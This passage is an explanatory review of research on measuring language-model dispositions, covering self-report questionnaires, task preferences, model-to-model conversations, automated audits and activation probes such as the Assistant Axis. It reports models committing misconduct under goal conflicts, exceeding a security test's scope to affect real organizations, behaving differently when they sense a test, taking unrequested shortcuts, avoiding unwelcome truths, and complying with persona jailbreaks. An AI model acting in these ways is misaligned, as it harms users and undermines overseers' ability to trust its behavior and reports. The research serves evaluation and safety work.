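The first fraction is what the strategic factors explain by themselves, and the second is what they add when the other factors are already in the regression. If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the share is 55%. In the study, the share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with conclusive data. It did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

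The other half of the explained behavior included responses to what the operator asked for, not just reactions to arbitrary wording. Two of the four largest effects came from non-strategic instructions, one to avoid misaligned behavior and one on whether to act independently. The name of the reasoning tag, the factor closest to pure wording, had very little effect. The share also depends on which factors and settings the researchers chose, just as variance shares depend on the prompts.

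More irrelevant content in the test environment increased misconduct in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. The amount of irrelevant content could therefore change how these companies' models compare.

The most general tendencies involved goals. In separate analyses of each model in each environment, a stated goal or a goal conflict increased misconduct in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. This consistency is good evidence that the effect does not come from one oddly worded scenario.

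Testing whether behavior holds across situations does not reveal the motive. In one environment, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and recent Claude models nearly always sent it unless there was a goal conflict. When they didn't, they had often asked the user for clarification, which may be a reasonable response to a tense situation. In general, the models behaved much the same whether or not misconduct would succeed. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, although the cue about success was subtler than the others.

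The way researchers develop a scenario can create false effects. Suppose a team revises a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves. Removing the threat will then probably reduce misconduct even if the threat was irrelevant, because almost any change disrupts the combination of details that happened to produce it. Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise their environments because early versions produced almost no misconduct, but they limited this problem by testing revisions on randomly chosen models and settings. The environments were still designed to provoke misconduct, and the Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they were being tested, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

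### What a model says about itself and what it does

If models described themselves accurately, a questionnaire would be a much easier way to find their dispositions. Many studies use questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Models' answers often look stable, but that stability can come from a habit of answering in a certain way.

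For example, if agreement always counts as extraverted, a model that agrees with everything will look consistently extraverted. Reversing half the items, much as Bianchi and colleagues reversed their political questions, would expose the habit. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models questionnaires and behavioral tasks, and found that a test's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of its items on which the trait and the answering habit would lead to opposite answers.

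*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found more support for questionnaires. Repeated tests contained stable information specific to each model, although recognizing a model across languages was harder than within one language. The two results are compatible, since an answering habit can also be stable and specific to a model. Neither shows whether the answers predict anything else.

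*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' ratings of their own personality traits with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking, and moral dilemmas in which the model could change its answer after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose results were clearly better than chance.

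This part of the study was a demanding test because the researchers looked for links between traits and behavior within each model, across three ordinary system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repeats. If a model's traits hardly vary between such conditions, there is little variation for its behavior to correlate with.

The second part avoids that problem because its personas changed the self-ratings substantially. The researchers tried to use a model's scores to predict whether it had received an agreeable persona. Across three ways of writing the persona, the regression coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-rated agreeableness and between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. So the persona changed what the models said about themselves far more than how readily they gave in to a user.

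Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked 11 models about the exact behavior they were going to test, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in the game. In the same conversation, these answers correlated with behavior at .40 on average, excluding the implicit-bias task. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing. The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations:

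| Behavior | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior with and without the questionnaire present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the agreement between words and actions disappeared. In a shared conversation, the model's questionnaire answers are part of its input for the task, and they seem to have influenced what it did. The last column supports this, because the pattern of sycophancy across test conditions with the questionnaire was unrelated to the pattern without it. These correlations do not measure a model's average sycophancy, which could be high and steady in both settings.

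Implicit bias was stable, but models produced more stereotyped associations in conditions where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. A developer who relied on the self-report questionnaire would consistently draw the wrong conclusion about implicit bias.

Realistic requests for advice show a similar gap. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. The researchers sampled 20 free-form replies to each situation from each of 25 models and used another model to classify the advice.

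The comparison between advice and self-reports used only situations on which people disagreed, so that a model would not be marked inconsistent for giving the obviously right advice. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to acting impulsively in half of these situations. The rankings are better evidence of inconsistency, because a model that rated itself as more impulsive than another often did not give more impulsive advice.

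The models' advice was very repeatable. Even where people were evenly split, a model's 20 replies agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. Models from different families agreed at least 83% of the time. So the models had strong and largely shared tendencies, even though their self-reports were only weakly related to their advice. The instruction to commit to one action probably made the advice more uniform than it would be in ordinary chats.

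The gap between self-report and behavior seems to persist even when the questionnaire was not designed for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from models' behavior and had 151 people rate 2,500 open-ended replies. Self-report and behavior agreed only on verbosity. For risk-taking, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) suggests an internal reason, since changing self-reports and changing behavior involved nearly unrelated directions in the models' activations.

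### Designing a sound stability test

A sound test needs repeated runs, but it also needs a sample of wordings and situations. If an experimenter samples *S* situations, *W* wordings of each and *R* runs of each wording, the variance of a model's average score is approximately:

situation variance / *S* + wording variance / (*SW*) + run variance / (*SWR*)

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points across situations, across wordings and across repeated runs. Running one prompt a hundred times leaves an error of about 14 points, because repetition reduces only the error from variation between runs. Spreading the same hundred runs over ten situations, with five wordings each and two runs per wording, reduces the error to about 3.6 points.

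The rewordings should include more than near-identical phrases. In a test of honesty, persuasion or sycophancy, an experimenter can use changes that range from typing errors through different tones to a hypothetical framing, and compare how much each one shifts the model's behavior with how much the behavior varies when the original wording is repeated. Someone should check that the question still has the same meaning in each version. When a change alters the situation, the experimenter should keep the results for the two situations separate, because an average would hide the difference if the model were warm in one and harsh in the other.

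The tasks should resemble the use the researcher wants to predict, and the score should come from what the model does in them. A questionnaire can still be worth testing as an easier substitute. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend giving it in a separate conversation from the tasks, so that the model's description of itself cannot influence the behavior it is supposed to predict.

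## What models do when the user asks for little or nothing

The experiments so far gave the model a specific question or task, which partly determined what it produced. Researchers can instead give the model almost no input and observe what it does. They can also let users ask for anything and look for what one model's replies have in common. Both approaches are meant to reveal default behavior, though even a prompt that names no subject can suggest who wrote it and why.

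### Near-empty prompts

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models 36 openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." Some openings were only punctuation. They left out the *chat template*, the markers that indicate which text comes from the user and where the model's turn begins. Each model wrote 16,000 continuations, and another language model labeled their topics.

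| Model family | Programming and math | Religion | Programming text at an advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | below 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and math 24.6%. Llama wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%), and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A subject can distinguish one family from the others and still be a small part of its output. For example, DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the other families did, but religion made up less than 5% of its output.

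The openings somewhat affected what the models wrote about. Models produced more medicine and biology after phrases such as "This article presents," and more math and programming after conversational phrases and bare punctuation.

About 6.8% of the outputs degenerated into repeating one phrase at least five times in a row. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. GPT-OSS often repeated empty code blocks. Polite expressions such as "let me know" appeared in more than a quarter of the repetitive outputs from both GPT-OSS and Qwen. One Llama output repeated links to real social media accounts. A DeepSeek output contained a math problem labeled as coming from a human and a solution labeled as coming from "gpt".

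Much of this looks like traces of training data. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen trained on many exam questions. The DeepSeek output is formatted like a common type of chat dataset, although the model may have invented the contents. But a trace of training data can also be a disposition, since a model gets its dispositions from training. It is more useful to ask when the tendency appears. Here it appears when the chat template is missing, which people who use an assistant normally never encounter.

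When the researchers put the template back, models often responded to an opening such as "Let's think step by step" with a question about what the user wanted to think through. That question is better evidence of the assistant's default behavior than the fiction or the code. The template also made the models' responses more alike. When asked for a metaphor about time, 14 models using the template mostly compared it to a river or a weaver, but offered mirrors, currencies and shadows without the template.

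All 16 models had been post-trained, so their outputs don't show what each stage of training contributed. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, using a questionnaire about what the world is like. The base version rated how good, safe and alive the world is within the normal human range, and the post-trained version gave lower ratings on all three. A similar comparison with near-empty prompts would show whether the favorite subjects predate post-training.

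### Recognizing a model from its writing

Kwon and Zou also trained a classifier to identify the source of a single continuation. It identified the correct family 80.4% of the time and the correct model 49.6% of the time. Always guessing Qwen, which supplied seven of the 16 models, would have been correct about the family about 44% of the time, and guessing a model at random would have been correct about 6% of the time.

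Ordinary chat replies can be even easier to trace to the model that wrote them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model, and it correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% by chance. The task was easier than Kwon and Zou's because it involved only five models, all from different companies. When Sun and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 instead, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance.

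Shuffling the words in each reply hardly reduced accuracy, which means that much of the signal is in which words a model uses. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the replies, and well above chance after they were summarized, so some of the signal must be in the content. For example, ChatGPT tended to explain things in depth, while Claude was more concise.

The signal also carried over to different users' requests. The researchers trained a classifier on four small open models' replies to mostly artificial prompts, then tested it on their replies to messages from two collections of real chats. It was 89.9% accurate on one collection and 92.4% on the other. These tests varied the requests but did not isolate the effect of who made them. Kwon and Zou extend the finding to newer models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, though without using the chat template.

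A recognizable style is a baseline difference between models, but it may have nothing to do with values. Suppose two assistants both praise every version of the umbrella plan, and one always begins with "Certainly!" A classifier could tell them apart perfectly even though they flatter the author equally. High accuracy shows that a difference is consistent, but the difference may still be small or unimportant.

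A shared style is also weak evidence of shared values. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's text can inherit its idiosyncrasies, but the two might still treat users differently. A better test of values would give the classifier only each assistant's verdicts on a set of business plans, without the wording. If the classifier could still identify the assistants, they would differ in judgment and not just in vocabulary.

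### Choosing a task and then doing it

Letting a model choose between tasks is a more direct way to study its tendencies. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start on the task it chose. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain tasks and take no position on whether models experience anything.

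In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The gap between tedious and creative tasks was larger for more capable models. The researchers call this tedium aversion, but a tendency to avoid errors could produce the same choices, because the tedious tasks also had right and wrong answers and a longer list offered more chances to make a mistake.

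The second experiment used 180 questions that people had asked on the website Quora and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. To write the leisure questions, the researchers let models write whatever they liked and then worked backward to questions that would produce similar text. From the choices, they computed a score for each type of question on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If the scores of two options differ by *D* points, the model chooses the higher one with probability:

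1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of request was typically over 600 points, which corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the preferred type. Nearly every model put leisure questions first, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments scored low in all 20 models. However, a language model helped write the leisure questions, and models generally preferred well-written questions, so some of the apparent preference for leisure may be due to how well those questions were written.

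Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose one over a comparable question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". It differs from the sycophancy measured in the experiments on askers because no answer shifts toward a user's view. The umbrella author, who sends only one question, would still get an answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would be honest. The finding also depends on judgments about which truths are unwelcome. The main analysis used each model's own labels, and the models agreed only moderately with one another.

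These choices seem to reflect the models more than the particular prompts, for two reasons. The researchers randomized the order of the options and corrected for models that favored the first or second position. The models also ranked the ten question types similarly, with a median correlation of .79 between pairs of models. They agreed less in the third experiment, which used work tasks from 44 occupations, where correlations were typically .5 to .6. Professional and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest.

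Wang and colleagues conclude that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. This is plausible but untested, since they had no base models for comparison. Having the model perform the task it chose guarantees only that the choice determines what it writes next, and does not make dull work a burden to the model as it is to a person.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared Claude models' stated interests with their choices. They asked the models what they would most like to talk about, using three phrasings 100 times each. The models then explored a virtual building whose four rooms contained messages on their stated interests, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Stated preferences and behavior correlated reliably in some models and conditions, and less well in others.

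Even an invitation to do anything is a request, and its form affects what models do. When Wang and colleagues gave the 20 models "free time" to write, a judge model labeled 336 of the 400 essays contemplative. The most common themes were memory (38 essays) and attention (28). When the researchers offered free time with a web browser and a programming tool, the models did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The essays may therefore be similar because of what models have learned about how a free essay should sound, rather than because of a general interest in memory and silence.

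### Two copies of a model in conversation

Researchers can also replace the user with a second copy of the model. In the best-known result, from Claude's developer Anthropic, copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and near-silence. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that conversations repeatedly settle into. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that the pattern appeared in more than 90% of these conversations.

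Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether other models do the same. They ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models, starting with "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt that set no task. Four models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached spiritual or symbolic exchanges within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The pattern therefore occurs in models from several companies, but is not common to all of Anthropic's models. The open-ended prompt may have encouraged reflection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, also classified the conversations.

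A second copy may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that models from different families described their state in similar terms when each was instructed, on its own, to keep attending to its own processing. But these instructions supplied the subject, so the similarity is weaker evidence of what models drift toward unprompted.

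Ko and Geiping assigned two copies of a model one of 20 controversial topics to debate for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that what remained reflected framing and style more than subject. Conversations that began in the same region moved apart, and each model's final messages ended up in a region of their own.

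A score above 1 on their main measure of this separation does not show that two models separated, although they interpret it that way. The measure divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of the first model's messages around their own center. That average squared distance always equals the spread of the first model's messages, plus the spread of the second's, plus the squared distance between their centers. The score therefore exceeds 1 whenever the second model's messages have any spread, and two identical sets of messages would score 2. The reported scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. The controls provide better evidence, because models still separated when they had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and selected debates returned to similar regions when the researchers repeated them.

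When different models debated each other, some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A model can therefore respond to its partner and also shape what that partner sends back.

It is hard to infer a model's ordinary behavior from a conversation between two copies of it, because each copy's message takes the user's place in the other's input, so a small tendency can grow. If every message were 5% more effusive than the one before, the sixtieth would be about 18 times as effusive as the first. A human who replied in a neutral tone might prevent this growth entirely. The end of such a conversation is therefore more reliable evidence of a tendency's direction than of its strength.

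### Misconduct that the user did not request

Whether the user asked for a behavior matters particularly when the behavior is harmful. A model that helps a user commit fraud on request has a different disposition from one that deceives a user who only wanted a report. Anthropic measures both behaviors with an automated audit and publishes results in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models.

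When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its headline figure for misaligned behavior covered both the model's own actions, such as deception, and its cooperation with misuse by a user. A model could become less deceptive and more obedient to harmful requests without any change in that figure.

The system cards also report some components separately. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behavior overall than Opus 5, and that it was somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization it could not verify. The higher overall score therefore does not imply that Mythos 5.1 started more misconduct on its own.

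Some cases fit neither category. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The tester had asked for the data but not for those actions.

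The audit can also make it harder to separate the user's influence from the model's own dispositions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes about 2,300 sessions in which one model investigates another and a third scores the result. The investigator writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tools. It can also write part of the tested model's turn, or rewind the conversation and try again.

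Each of these powers can make the model's contribution look larger than it was. Suppose the investigator plays the umbrella author and asks for a loan application that is "as convincing as possible", and the model invents sales figures. The user did not ask for false figures, but they would help make the application convincing. If the investigator had already written an opening paragraph in the model's name with one invented figure, the model would be continuing a deception it did not start. A judge who saw only the finished transcript might score both cases as deception the model started.

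Rewinding causes a different problem. If a model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each attempt, an investigator who makes 30 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it shows that the behavior is possible, but treating 45% as its frequency would greatly overstate how often it occurs. An auditor can reduce these problems by reporting the rate across all attempts and using *counterfactual replay*, which means rerunning a recorded conversation with one part changed. Here, the auditor would remove the hint or the prewritten text and check whether the misconduct still occurs.

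The model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that this recognition influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

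Two other results suggest that recognizing a test can affect requested and unrequested misconduct differently. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in that older model, the main change was a modest rise in cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined shortcuts that nobody had requested. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took them in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark. This was a quick test in a single environment designed to tempt the model, but it shows that one sentence from the tester can change how often a model appears to misbehave unprompted.

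## Measurements inside the model

Anthropic could look for test awareness in its audits because a developer can inspect the numbers inside a model as well as its replies. The same kind of inspection might reveal whether a user has moved a model away from its usual character, even when the wording of its replies barely shows it.

The sycophancy experiments changed a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations, the numbers it uses to represent text. These numbers work like the coordinates of a point, so a direction can also serve as a scale for replies, for example from angry to calm. Researchers find a reply's position on the scale, called its *projection*, by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products.

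With only two activations and the direction (0.6, 0.8), a reply at (10, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. A reply at (3, 4) has a projection of 5, so it is lower on the scale. A reply at (2, 11) has the same projection as the first reply even though its activations are quite different, because a projection measures only how replies differ along one direction.

### The Assistant Axis

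Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for where the assistant persona sits among the other characters a model can play. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, including consultant, pirate and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 replies per role.

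A judge model labeled how fully each reply took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They averaged the activations of the remaining replies for each role, keeping full and partial role-play separate, which gave between 377 and 463 points per model. They calculated the directions in which these points varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary replies lay almost at the professional end.

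The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* in a way that is simpler and easier to repeat in other models. They subtracted the average activations for all the fully played characters from the average activations for the ordinary replies. Activations with a high projection onto this axis resemble those of the ordinary assistant, while those with a low projection resemble those of other characters. The projection doesn't show which character, since an angel and a demon, for example, were about equally far from the assistant.

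Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behavior by adding it to or subtracting it from the activations while the models wrote. When pushed away from the assistant, models that would normally play a lawyer or a debugger while still calling themselves an AI became more likely to claim a human name or a past. Pushed further, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. Base models pushed toward the assistant more often described themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists, so some of the assistant's character predates post-training.

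### Which conversations cause drift

*Persona drift* is movement away from the assistant end during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users who did not try to get around the tested models' safeguards. Each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed within the assistant's usual range when they helped with code or writing, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

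Projections also depended on the type of message. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them high, while disclosures of distress, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice lowered them.

The meaning of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the model's previous position. Their analysis cannot fully separate these influences, because a distressed message usually follows other distressed messages and so also reflects the earlier conversation. Putting the same message at the end of different conversations would be a better test.

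A user can also reverse a shift in a model's projection. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. Later questions about ordinary investment research returned Qwen's projection to the normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

Very long coding sessions may change a model more than these short ones did. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) gave 23 models excerpts from a real coding session and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. After meaningless filler of the same length, one model said it had no preference, but after the real session it chose Python. The session lowered 17 of the 23 models' ratings for assistant-like answers by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

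This is a behavioral score, like those for persona prompts, so it does not show whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis. Naming a favorite language is also harmless. But the control sessions, which were unrelated or shuffled, had a similar effect, so the drift did not depend on what this particular user had asked for. Much of the text in such a session also comes from the model and its tools.

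### Holding a model near the assistant

Drift is more worrying if it makes harm more likely. Lu and colleagues started conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models complied more often when their first reply was further from the assistant. The correlations were .39 to .52 in absolute value, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variance in compliance. Harm also depended on the role, with the demon role producing more harmful responses than the angel role.

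*Activation capping* keeps the projection from falling below a chosen value:

new activations = *h* + max(*τ* − *h* · *v*, 0) × *v*

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the axis scaled to length 1, *h* · *v* for the projection and *τ* for the lowest projection allowed. Despite its name, the method sets a floor. If *τ* is 8, it raises a projection of 5 by adding 3 units along the axis and leaves a projection of 10 unchanged.

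The researchers applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in this case by assigning it a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a reduction of that size. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same tests, so the results on new prompts might be somewhat worse.

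They then replayed several conversations with the user's messages unchanged and capping switched on. In one, a simulated user had become convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen originally replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it expressed uncertainty about AI consciousness and encouraged healthier behavior. This counterfactual replay changed the model's internal state while keeping the user's words the same, so it shows that the harm also depended on that state.

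Movement along the axis does not always cause the behavior that accompanies it. In *Social Priors* (2026), versions of a model trained on different descriptions of AI users all moved away from the assistant end of the axis. Capping that movement did not change how readily they endorsed claims from their own training material. Measuring the movement without capping it could have led a researcher to conclude that it caused the endorsement.

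The axis can also fit some users' conversations better than others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the assistant directions of different languages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to the English direction averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. A low reading on an English axis could therefore partly reflect the user's language. The evidence on drift is also limited because Lu and colleagues used simulated users and did not test leading commercial models or reasoning models.

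### A preference direction that follows the persona

A model also has internal signals that track which options it favors, and these can change with its character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and computed from the choices how strongly each model preferred each task. They trained a *probe*, a formula that predicts these preferences by projecting the model's activations onto a direction. For new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured preferences at about .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen.

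The team trained the probe only on the ordinary assistant, for which it scored harmful replies lower than benign ones. When Gemma played an evil character, the same probe scored the harmful replies higher. The scores did not reverse for a control probe that used another model's representation of the same text, which suggests the original probe tracks the active character's evaluation and not just the subject matter. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign replies shrank but did not reverse.

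The researchers also strengthened the direction in Gemma's activations for one task and weakened it for the other. Gemma then chose the strengthened task about 99% of the time. With six other personas, the average was about 95%. This intervention could even make the evil character choose a benign task, so the direction does not simply increase obedience to the persona prompt.

In open-ended replies, strengthening the direction made the evil character more evil and a contrarian more contrarian. It did not make the ordinary assistant measurably evil, but strengthening the direction enough raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

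The model's personas seem to share a mechanism that marks options as attractive, with the active persona helping to determine which options it marks. The results fit this explanation better than one fixed set of preferences, because strengthening a fixed set should pull every persona toward the same choices. A strong "preference" signal in a harmful reply is therefore weak evidence that the model would favor the same thing in its usual persona.

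The sharing between characters is far from complete. For the evil persona, the probe's predictions correlated with actual preferences at only .24, though assuming that the persona shared the assistant's preferences would have done worse, at −.15. The researchers could not reproduce the steering effect in Qwen, and the probe did not transfer between the ordinary Qwen and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Smaller models may share more of this machinery between characters than larger ones do.

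### Shifts, rotations and mixing

An instruction can rearrange a model's activations in ways that a single projection misses. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or photos with different questions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?" They looked for the simplest mathematical rule that would turn the activations under one question into those under another.

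If each photo is a point in a cloud, a change of question might do any of the following:

| Change | Effect on the cloud |
|---|---|
| Shift | Slides every point by the same amount |
| Rotation and even scaling | Turns the whole cloud, or makes it larger or smaller |
| Uneven scaling | Stretches it more in some directions than in others |
| Linear mixing | Combines dimensions, so some points move closer together and others further apart |
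| Nonlinear change | Bends it in ways that the simpler rules cannot describe |

The shift explained the largest part of the change. Linear mixing came next, followed by rotation and uniform scaling, and the other two added little. But shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling a cloud preserves the relative distances between its points, so it cannot bring together photos with the same number of people. Linear mixing was the simplest rule that nearly reproduced the grouping needed for the new question.

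To test whether these changes affect behavior, the researchers replaced the activations under one question with their transformed versions. A shift alone made the models' answers fit the other question noticeably better, and the more flexible rules improved the fit further.

Capping shifts activations along one line, and a projection measures movement only along that line. Two users could therefore lower an assistant's projection by the same amount while changing how it represents their conversations in very different ways. Cheng and Kriegeskorte varied short task instructions, so it is still unknown whether emotional conversations and personas change activations in the same proportions.

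### Whether the assistant is the model's own character

These measurements bear on a disagreement about what the assistant is. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character. The three researchers are unsure how complete this account is, and they describe several views of what else might influence behavior. Each view has different implications for behavior across users:

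| View | Source of the behavior | What should persist across users |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The character, run by a model with no goals of its own | The character's habits, until the conversation calls up a different character |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature wearing a mask) | A model with its own goals, which plays the assistant to serve them | The model's goals, even when the persona changes |
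| Router | A simple mechanism that picks whichever character serves a trained goal, such as keeping users engaged | The result, although different users may meet different characters |
| Actor | Another humanlike character who is playing the assistant | The assistant's habits, until the actor has a reason to distort the role |
| Narrative | A story that the model is continuing, with the assistant in it | The course of the story, so behavior may change at similar points in long conversations |

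Ko and Geiping summarize a related argument by the writer nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the assistant underspecified, like a fictional character whose author left gaps. If so, its behavior should be consistent across users in situations that training covered and depend more on the user elsewhere.

The evidence does not settle whether a single agent lies behind all of a model's personas, but it counts against the most extreme versions of that view. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences common to all personas, which such an agent might have. Post-trained models also show few signs of coherent goals when they continue text outside a chat. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file.

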